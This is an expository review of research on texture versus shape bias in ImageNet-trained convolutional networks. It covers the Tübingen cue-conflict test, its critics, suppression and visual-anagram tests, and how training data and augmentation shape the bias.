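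People favoured shape in all 16 categories, but the networks' preference for texture was much stronger in some categories than in others.

The exact percentages for a network can also vary between studies. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same pictures and measured a shape bias of 28.2% for their version of AlexNet, 19.5% for ResNet-50 and 11.2% for VGG-16. The three networks rank in the same order as before, but AlexNet's score is almost 15 points lower.

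Hermann and colleagues also report the raw shares behind these scores, which show how many answers the formula drops:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% |

People also gave many answers that matched neither cue. According to the 2020 figures from Geirhos and colleagues, the ten participants chose the shape category for 62% to 86% of the pictures, averaging about 78%. Since texture answers were so rare, roughly a fifth of their answers must have matched neither. A computer paired the photographs at random and merged them, and many of the results were hard for anyone to recognise.

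ResNet-50 gave the texture answer on about half of the pictures, and on most of the others it identified neither the shape nor the texture. The texture paper's statement that a cat with an elephant's texture "is an elephant to CNNs, and still a cat to humans" therefore needs qualifying. Still, ResNet-50 gave the shape answer only 11.7% of the time, less than twice the 6.25% expected from random clicking, while people chose the shape more than three times out of four. The gap between people and networks is far too large for the discarded answers to explain.

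### Telling people which cue to use

One might object that people noticed both the cat and the elephant skin, and chose "cat" only because they thought the question was about the object, not its surface. The experiment would then have measured how people understand an instruction, and a network has no comparable understanding of what the experimenter wants.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two more groups of ten people, who saw the same 1,280 pictures. They told one group to ignore the textures and click on the shape. This group gave almost the same answers as people who got the neutral instruction, so people seem to use shape by default.

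The experimenters told the other group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but these people still showed a substantial shape bias. They were also slower, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 under the neutral instruction and 827 for the group told to use shape. If people had seen both cues equally well and had only been choosing between them, the instruction to use texture should have reversed their answers.

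The controls therefore rule out the wording of the question as the source of the human shape bias, but they don't explain why texture was so hard to report. The difficulty might be a general feature of human vision, or the textures in these pictures might be hard to recognise in a fifth of a second. All three groups also used the same response screen, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) raises the objection that the screen's icons encourage people to match shapes.

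In a third control, the researchers cut texture photographs to the outline of an object instead of using style transfer. One such picture showed a cat-shaped piece of elephant skin on a white background. The 32 new participants again favoured shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than before. Geirhos and colleagues considered these pictures harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less clearly, but the weaker effect is a first sign that the size of the bias depends on how researchers create the conflict between shape and texture.

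### Local and global shape

Psychologists in Los Angeles and Nevada had independently made almost the same kind of picture. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled each with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. They then showed the pictures to VGG-19.

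VGG-19's first choice among the 1,000 ImageNet classes matched the shape in five pictures, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. It classified an airplane with an otter's fur as a hatchet, for example. Baker and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that the network gave to the shape and texture labels, whatever their rank. Texture had the higher probability in 23 pictures and shape in 17. The result depended heavily on the kind of object, with shape ahead for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals.

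This is much weaker evidence for texture bias than the Tübingen result. Baker and colleagues concluded only that texture seems to be about as strong a cue as shape. The group's later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the finding as showing that networks classify by texture when the two conflict, but the original numbers don't support that for manufactured objects.

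In the more original part of their study, Baker and colleagues tested what kind of shape information a network can use. They worried that a network might have learned about shape but that other cues outweighed it in its answers, so they tried pictures without helpful texture. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave the right first answer for any of 20 glass figurines (VGG-19 labelled a glass goose a "web site") or any of 40 outline drawings. But VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for 20 of 40 plain black silhouettes, so it could use some information from the contours.

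VGG-19 labelled a bear silhouette drawn with straight edges as a warplane or a stretcher, and AlexNet labelled a lion as a goose. From these mistakes, Baker and colleagues guessed that the networks used small pieces of contour, such as a curve or a corner, but not how the pieces fit together.

To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version, they cut up each object and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Separate groups of ten students viewed the two versions for one second each and wrote down what they saw.

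| Version of the six silhouettes | VGG-19 (right label in top five) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

A student no longer sees a hammer when its hooks and shafts are in the wrong places, but VGG-19 still had "hammer" among its best guesses. This agrees well with the BagNet results. VGG-19 seems to use small pieces of shape, such as the curve of a hammer's claw, but not global shape.

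Baker and colleagues went further and concluded that such networks don't appear to represent global shape at all. Six pictures are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Rearranging the parts did affect the network, which gave the right label a probability 2.3 times higher on average when the object was intact. The objection about unfamiliar pictures also applies to the sawtooth result, because few photographs in ImageNet contain objects with zigzag edges. VGG-19 often labeled the sawtooth pictures as a curly-haired breed of dog, such as a poodle, so it may have treated the zigzags as fur.

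### An earlier bias towards shape

These findings seem to contradict those of Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who had reported a bias towards shape a year earlier in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. The researchers borrowed their method from studies of how children learn words. A psychologist shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax", and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the one with the same shape.

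Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind gave a network called Inception pictures in sets of three. One set consisted of a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork (the same shape in another colour) and a silver guitar capo (the same colour in another shape). They recorded the activity in the network's last layer for each picture and checked whether the activity for the black fork or the capo was closer to that for the silver fork. They defined shape bias as the proportion of cases in which the shape match was closer. It was 68% on 50 sets of photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% on 30 sets they had collected online.

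They also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their shape bias varied, with a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of about five percentage points on the laboratory photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested one trained copy of each network, so small differences between their networks may also be partly due to chance.

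Both results can be true, because Ritter and colleagues compared shape only with colour. A network that gives most weight to texture, less to shape and least to colour would show a shape bias in one experiment and a texture bias in the other. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, also suggest that the earlier shape bias may have come from limiting the comparison to colour. The greyscale test supports this explanation, since the networks recognised objects just as well without colour.

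The tuning fork example also doesn't show whether the network matched the overall shape or only local details. A black fork and a silver one have the same outline, but they also both have straight-edged prongs and probably smooth metal. A network that detected only these local details would still have chosen the shape match.

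## Did the cue-conflict test measure texture bias correctly?

The test showed which cue standard CNNs follow when shape and texture disagree. But its pictures exaggerated how strongly the networks favour texture, and it couldn't measure how much they depend on texture in an ordinary photograph. Critics have objected to the pictures, the response screen and the score. The most direct challenge is the 2025 paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Tom Burgert, Begüm Demir and two colleagues in Berlin and Trento.

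### Preferring a cue and relying on it

Burgert and colleagues distinguish a network's preference for a cue from its reliance on that cue. The network prefers whichever cue determines its answer when two cues conflict. Its reliance on a cue is the accuracy it loses when that cue is removed from an ordinary picture.

A network can follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet still recognize objects from either cue alone. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cat by giving each animal points and picking the one with the most. The fur gives "cat" 3 points and the outline gives it 2. If the cat has elephant skin instead of fur, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network picks "elephant". If the fur is instead removed from the original photograph, the outline still gives "cat" 2 points and no other animal has any, so the network picks "cat". If only the outline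 is removed, the network still picks "cat" because the fur gives it 3 points.

The Tübingen experiment measured preference, but Geirhos and colleagues hypothesised more broadly that textures are "more important" than global shapes for recognising objects. That sounds more like a claim about reliance, which a conflict experiment can't establish by itself.

### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies the elephant-skin texture to the whole image, including the background around the cat. A CNN gathers local evidence from every position. Burgert and colleagues argue that the background therefore adds to the evidence for "elephant", while only the cat itself provides evidence for "cat".

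Tartaglini and colleagues had already tested this in 2022. They faded the background of the Tübingen pictures to white in six steps. They then used a procedure from studies of children, which discards no trials. They compared each picture with one that had the same shape and another that had the same texture, and counted a shape decision if the network's internal response to the picture was closer to its response to the shape match than to the texture match.

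With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 made shape decisions in 2% of trials, a stronger texture bias than in the original test. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. A vision transformer and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, reached 70% to 80% shape decisions. The original classification procedure produced much the same pattern, so the new procedure did not cause the change.

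In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the background test on 86 models. Masking the background raised shape bias substantially across the models. The gain was about as large as that from training a network on stylized pictures, even though masking does not change the network.

This is strong evidence that the background inflated the original figures, but the white background isn't neutral either, because it removes texture and also gives the object a clean outline, which few objects have in real photographs. A ResNet-50 with random weights also made mostly shape decisions in the comparison test. It had learned nothing about shapes, so it was probably responding to the pixels that overlapped when two pictures had the same object in the same place. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved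 the objects to random positions, and all the networks still chose shape more often than chance. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, however, some of the networks preferred texture when the objects were large.

In the original paper, the networks still favoured texture when tested on filled silhouettes, which had no texture in the background. This partly answers the objection about background texture. However, Tartaglini and colleagues point out that filling a silhouette also erases inner contours, such as a cat's eyes, which they kept in their own pictures.

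A toy experiment also suggests that a CNN can favor texture over shape even when the background is plain. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, trained small networks to distinguish squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so either shape or texture was enough to tell them apart. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the CNN classified the images by texture. The networks weren't trained on photographs, so the result doesn't show how strong the bias is in a network trained on ImageNet.

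### What people could see in the pictures

Tartaglini and colleagues first objected that the silhouette-like icons on the Tübingen response screen steered people towards shape. This objection affects only the human results, since the networks saw no icons.

A simpler reason people rarely chose texture may be that many evidently couldn't tell which texture they were supposed to see. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape category in some cue-conflict images and the texture category in others. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

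People recognised the texture photographs when shown alone, so they seem to have trouble recognising a texture only when it is merged with a competing shape. The human shape bias of 95.9% is therefore hard to interpret, because people can't choose a texture they don't recognise.

Networks may have had an advantage over people in the cue-conflict test because style transfer copies a texture by matching statistics of a CNN's internal activations. This preserves what a CNN measures, whether or not a person can still see it. Style transfer also gives researchers little control over how visible each cue is. For example, Kim and colleagues show a keyboard that is barely visible after being merged with elephant skin, and a bear that is hard to make out among clocks.

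The test also doesn't fully separate the cues. Burgert and colleagues note that the "texture" of a chair includes its colours and pieces of its contours. Colour is probably a smaller problem than the contour pieces, since their ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale photographs.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict test with a suppression test, which weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy falls. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and mostly chose ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence.

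They removed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by using a 6 × 6 grid instead. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. It appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then clicked on a written category name or on "not clear", which avoided the problem with icons.

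The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept:

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
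| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded from this that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. The 28% depends somewhat on their scoring rule, which counted an answer only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. When they took the most probable category instead, the figure rose to 36%, still by far the lowest of the four for that network.

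Modern training raised it to 62% without any change in architecture. This training included stronger data augmentation, in which the network also trains on altered copies of the photographs. EfficientNet stayed at 24%, so recent methods don't always help. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some augmentation, such as blanking out squares of a picture, resembles the shuffling in their test. Part of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with damaged pictures.

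People followed shape almost every time in the Tübingen conflict test, yet lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when the 3 × 3 shuffle destroyed the arrangement of the whole picture. Their preference for shape evidently doesn't make them depend on an object's global shape in a photograph. The squares in a 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a cat's face, and the shuffle also keeps the fur and colours. When Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of plain silhouettes, which had no texture or colour, people recognised only 23% of them.

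The column for global shape is therefore weak evidence of whether a network uses an object's outline, because an observer who normally uses the outline may still recognise the object from a face in one square.

### Is local shape what the Tübingen group called texture?

Geirhos and colleagues' definition of texture includes some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. For example, Geirhos and colleagues count a shelf full of bottles as a texture, so the contour of each bottle would be part of that texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and would count the contours as local shape. Their filter mainly removes rapid local variation and fine detail, so it would smooth the labels and reflections on the shelf but leave the contours.

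In the original test, a network that answers "clock" to an airplane covered in clocks may have recognised the small clocks by their shape, but the Tübingen score still counts this as a texture answer.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it is also about which features networks use. A photograph of a single car may show two wheels, which are not a texture under either definition. If a network needs those wheels to recognise the car, "local shape" is the better name for what it uses. BagNets also used such features, including beaks and fingers.

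The results for individual classes support the same conclusion. Burgert and colleagues compared the 6 × 6 shuffle with the texture filter on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the shuffle did more harm in 88% of them. Classes that survived the shuffle unusually well included corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall. Most of these have a pattern that is still recognisable when cut up.

A picture is 224 pixels wide, so each square in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the 33-pixel patches of the largest BagNet. One might therefore expect this shuffle to barely affect a BagNet, and conclude from ResNet-50's collapse that ResNet-50 uses larger structures than a BagNet does.

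This conclusion doesn't follow, because BagNet's patches overlap and most of them would cross a seam between two squares, combining pieces from different parts of the photograph. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel square at only 5 of 37 horizontal positions and 5 of 37 vertical ones, or about 2% of all positions. Even the 9-pixel patches of the smallest BagNet avoid the seams at only about 61% of positions.

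So a network that used only small patches could also do badly on this test. The drop to 28% shows that ResNet-50 needs intact local structure, which counts against the idea that it relies only on extremely fine surface detail. The drop doesn't show that ResNet-50 combines parts into a whole object.

Shuffling also adds a grid of straight edges, which almost no photograph contains, and these edges may themselves lower accuracy. Burgert and colleagues list such artefacts among their limitations. Brendel and Bethge's texturised photographs lost their global arrangement without gaining a grid, and VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of them correctly. The network and pictures were different, but the contrast suggests that broken parts and artificial edges cause much of the loss in accuracy from shuffling.

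### Equal damage to shape and texture

A larger loss after removing shape could mean that the network relies more on shape, or just that the researchers damaged shape more severely. Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations with standard measures of image structure. By these measures, a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape.

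These percentages aren't on a common scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues showed in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) that moving a picture sideways by five pixels greatly lowers the measures of shape, although it doesn't change the category of the object shown. They proposed comparing alterations by how much each one makes categories harder to tell apart.

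For this they described each picture by a fixed set of simple image measurements, made without a neural network. In the space of these measurements, they computed how far apart the categories lie relative to the spread within each category. Call this ratio J. The damage done by an alteration is then:

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues used a blur to weaken texture and a rubber-like distortion to weaken shape, varied the strength of each, and compared the two at strengths that did equal damage. All five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy under the blur. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

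This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but equal damage doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the alterations were different too. The choice of alterations may matter more than the matching, since at one representative setting the five CNNs already kept less accuracy on average under blur (68.3%) than under distortion (72.3%) before any matching.

Blur removes small contours as well as surface detail, whereas distortion bends a wheel but keeps it in one piece. The result is therefore consistent with networks relying on local features of any kind. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, photographs and measurements they used.

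### The score and the permitted answers

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that a rising score doesn't prove a network has become better at using shape, since the network may only have become worse at using texture.

The Tübingen group can hardly dispute this, and Geirhos co-authored the paper by Gavrikov and colleagues on cue accuracy. The original paper also showed how many answers matched either cue, so the problem is more with later studies that report only the ratio.

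Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit", followed by "cat", and rabbits aren't among the categories, the test records "cat", and the network gets credit for recognising a cat it took for a rabbit. The Tübingen researchers had a good reason for the limit, since people chose from the same categories, but it changes the results.

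Surprisingly, limiting the allowed answers made the ImageNet-trained CNNs tested by Kim and colleagues look less biased towards texture than they were. Kim and colleagues report that, with the limit, the networks on average gave the shape category for 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture category for 30%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. Applying the usual formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 40% with the limit and 16% without it.

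### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, by texture. Each picture presents one cue as purely as possible, without a competing cue. People agreed much more on these pictures, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

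The new score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. First place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity. The preference for shape is:

shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

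A network with sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.6 has the same preference, 0.5, as one with 0.1 and 0.1, but the separate sensitivities show that the first network is much better at using both cues.

ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The two tests also gave different results for adversarial training, which is meant to make a network withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixels. It seemed to raise the preference for shape considerably on cue-conflict images, but on REFINED-BIAS it had no significant effect on preference and didn't improve sensitivity to either cue.

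Measuring the two sensitivities separately is a clear improvement, but the 0.49 figure doesn't refute the original result. It compares how well a network recognises clocks by shape with how well it recognises strawberries by texture. The network never has to choose between the two cues, so the test can't show which it would favour. Kim and colleagues also selected categories whose cues both people and networks could recognise, which makes a balanced result more likely.

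The validation of REFINED-BIAS is also somewhat circular. Its developers decided in advance which training methods should increase the preference for shape, then treated scores that matched those expectations as evidence for the test, even though a better test should have contradicted any expectation that was wrong.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues directly tested whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts, which none of the tests above do. They used visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

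The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the generator computes one change that would make the picture more like a wolf in one arrangement and another that would make it more like an elephant in the other. It combines the two changes, so the same pieces gradually become able to form either animal, depending on how they are arranged. The dataset has 72 such pairs and nine kinds of animal.

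A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of picture pairs in which it names both pictures correctly. Guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). A network that ignored how the pieces are arranged would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would score zero. Simply making a network worse at using texture can raise its shape bias but not its Configural Shape Score.

| Network | Configural Shape Score |
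|---|---|
| BagNets (three versions) | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without labels) | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (a vision transformer trained on pictures and captions) | 77.8% |

The low BagNet scores are a useful control because rearranging the pieces creates new patterns where their edges meet, and a network might have recognised the animals from those. BagNets can detect such patterns but scored little better than chance.

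ResNet-50 makes some use of arrangement. If its successes on the two pictures in a pair were independent, a score of 16.7% would mean it named about 41% of single pictures correctly, well above the 11% expected from guessing. Its score may understate its ability with more familiar pictures, because the test pictures are paintings in black on grey and ResNet-50 was trained on photographs.

Doshi and colleagues also compared the activity inside the networks. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activity than two wolves made from different pieces, even in the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another network trained on pictures and captions, this was true only of the earlier layers. By the last layer, the two wolves produced more similar activity than the wolf and the elephant, and sharing pieces no longer made any difference.

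Networks trained on stylized pictures had a much higher shape bias than ordinary networks, but their Configural Shape Scores on the anagrams were hardly any better. The stylized training had apparently taught them to disregard texture without teaching them much about whole shapes. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so shape bias accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the ability to use arrangement.

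### What survives of the original claim

The evidence still shows that standard ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture on the Tübingen pictures, and the preference is stronger when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are allowed as answers. The exact percentages don't apply to other pictures, because a white background is enough to bring ResNet-50 close to an even split between shape and texture. People also preferred shape in the filled silhouettes, which didn't use style transfer, but their 95.9% shape score in the cue-conflict test is probably due in part to textures they couldn't recognise.

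The claim that surface texture matters more than shape for recognising ordinary photographs has weaker support. The cue-conflict test did not measure this, and the two suppression studies altered images in different ways and reached opposite conclusions.

The contrast between local and global features is the best-supported part of the 2018 claim. It doesn't depend on style transfer or the shape-bias formula, and results from Baker and colleagues' silhouettes and from the visual anagrams support it. Burgert and colleagues, who reject texture bias, also find that CNNs depend on local features. A more defensible version of the claim would be that CNNs trained on ImageNet in the standard way recognise objects mainly by local features, including textures and small shapes, and make little use of how these fit together.

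## Where does texture bias come from, and does removing it make networks more robust?

Texture bias comes mainly from the images a CNN trains on and how training crops and alters them, and less from the architecture. Changing the training images can make the same CNN favour shape, and some of the resulting networks are also more robust to noise and other image corruption. Later experiments suggest that the variety of the new images made these networks robust, and that shape bias was mostly a side effect.

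### Stylized-ImageNet

If CNNs rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet, they should stop once texture no longer predicts the label. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used a program to give every photograph in the dataset the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. The style was applied at full strength, but the labels stayed the same, so a ring-tailed lemur in the brushwork of a seascape was still labeled "ring-tailed lemur".

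The program chose paintings at random, so the lemurs in this new dataset share no surface pattern, and the same brushwork can appear on a lemur, a truck or a teapot. A network therefore can't identify the class from the brushwork, but the outlines stay mostly intact.

The researchers stylized ImageNet with AdaIN, a faster style transfer method than the one used to make the cue-conflict images, which would have taken far too long for the whole dataset. Using two methods also made it less likely that a network would do well on the cue-conflict test just by adapting to one method's artefacts. This precaution doesn't fully remove the concern. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, object that the cue-conflict images are still close to the training data of a network trained on stylized pictures.

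The table gives top-five accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for BagNets, which can only use small patches:

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylized | Trained and tested on stylized | Trained on stylized, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
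| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% accuracy on stylized pictures after training on photographs, but 82.6% on photographs after training on stylized pictures. Some of that 82.6% may come from earlier training, because Geirhos and colleagues started the stylized training from a network already trained on ImageNet. They did this because it gave better results.

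BagNet-9's accuracy fell from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% on the stylized version, even when it was trained on stylized images. This is good evidence that stylization destroys the very fine patterns that are enough to classify ImageNet images. Some local information remains, because BagNet-33 still reached 48.9%, presumably because a beak or a wheel fits in one of its patches and survives stylization.

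ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81% after training on stylized images. AlexNet and VGG-16 also moved towards shape. ResNet-50 made the same shift on the filled silhouettes, which Geirhos and colleagues made without style transfer, so the change isn't only due to familiarity with stylized pictures.

### Is the architecture innocent?

Geirhos and colleagues inferred that texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Their experiment shows that ResNet-50 can favour shape, but it doesn't rule out that the architecture contributes to the bias. Texture is useless on Stylized-ImageNet, so any network that learns the task must use something else. The architecture might still lead a network to favour texture on ordinary photographs, where both cues work.

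If the training data cause texture bias, the amount of data doesn't seem to matter. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested a ResNet-50 trained without labels on a collection of 100 million additional images. Its shape bias was 21%, the same as the ordinary network's.

Hermann and colleagues examined the question more directly, first by testing whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. Their images included Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of little Fs. They trained some networks to name the large letter ("shape") and others to name the small one ("texture"). The comparison is fair because both tasks use the same 26 letters and differ only in scale.

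AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time for the large ones. CNNs can evidently learn shape without special difficulty when the labels depend on it. But each network had only one cue that predicted its labels, so the experiment doesn't show which cue it would have used if both had predicted them.

Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause in the standard training procedure. When a CNN trains on ImageNet, it usually sees a random crop of each photograph, enlarged to full size. The crop can cover as little as 8% of the picture. A crop of that size from a photograph of a cat may contain only a patch of its flank, which leaves the fur intact and removes the outline. Training on crops from the centre of the picture should therefore make shape a more reliable cue, and it did raise shape bias in all four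 networks tested:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |

The price was accuracy on ImageNet, which fell from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50. (This and the later accuracies count only a network's first guess, unless otherwise stated.)

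Altering the look of the pictures had a larger effect. ImageNet photographs are mostly well lit and sharp, while people see objects in dim light, in haze and out of focus. Hermann and colleagues therefore randomly distorted colours, blurred pictures or added noise during training. Rotating the pictures did nothing for shape bias, but noise alone raised it from 19.5% to 30.7%, and the effects added up:

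| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
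| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last network favours shape even though it wasn't trained on paintings. Its score rose both because it gave the shape answer for more pictures (38.3%, up from 11.7%) and because it gave the texture answer for fewer (23.3%, down from 48.4%).

Texture bias might also come from the labels. They distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds, many with similar shapes, so a network has to use the dogs' coats to tell them apart. Hermann and colleagues tested this idea by training networks without labels, then using labels only to train a classifier at the end. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 32.3% when it learned to predict how far a picture had been rotated, compared with 21.9% for ordinary labelled training. SimCLR, which trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But labelled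 training with SimCLR's alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations seem to matter more than the task. A third label-free method strengthened the texture bias, lowering the shape bias to 14.4%.

These results support the Tübingen inference but also change it. Random cropping is something engineers do to ImageNet pictures because it raises accuracy, not a property of the dataset itself. Texture bias comes from the "training data" only if that term means the pictures as the network receives them, after cropping and other alterations.

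Comparisons across image types also suggest that the cues a network uses depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues, who argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that these networks mainly use local shape, applied their suppression test to ResNet-50s trained on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. All the networks had the same architecture and standard training recipe. Performance dropped most when shape was disrupted for those trained on everyday photographs, while most of the medical ones depended heavily on colour and the aerial ones depended most on texture. The reliance on texture makes sense for aerial classes such as fields and residential areas, which look like textures from above.

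### How much does architecture matter?

Architecture had a modest effect in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues. AlexNet usually favoured shape more than ResNet-50, whatever the training task. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which lets the network weigh nearby positions by their content, hardly changed its shape bias (20.2%, against 23.2% for the original). Networks designed to imitate the primate visual system were no more biased towards shape as a group. The one that best matched brain and behavioural data had a shape bias of 20.3%.

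Some researchers have nevertheless tried to reduce texture bias by changing the architecture. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) proposes making a network's activity sparse, so that fewer units respond to each picture. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) call texture bias inherent to convolutional networks and propose a way to reduce it that takes less computation.

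Max-pooling keeps only the strongest response within a small window. Dilation spaces out the positions the window covers, so each output draws on a larger area of the picture. Sawada and colleagues took a ResNeXt-50 (a relative of ResNet-50) pretrained on ImageNet, doubled the spacing in its max-pooling, froze all its filters and trained only the final classifier on six small datasets. They expected the larger area to favour shape.

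| Dataset | Accuracy, original spacing | Accuracy, doubled spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

This is weak evidence for a shift towards shape. Accuracy fell on sketches, which contain almost nothing but shape. Sawada and colleagues inferred the shift from these accuracies rather than from a test that sets shape against texture. The filters had also learned to work with the original spacing, so the change may simply have damaged the network. Such damage would show most on dog breeds, since the dog pictures come from ImageNet, the dataset used to train the original network.

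The effects of training are large compared with these. Colour distortion, blur, noise, wider crops and longer training raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 43 points, and stylization raised it by 59. Architecture limits what a network can learn, as BagNets show, but the training images explain most of the difference in shape bias among ordinary CNNs.

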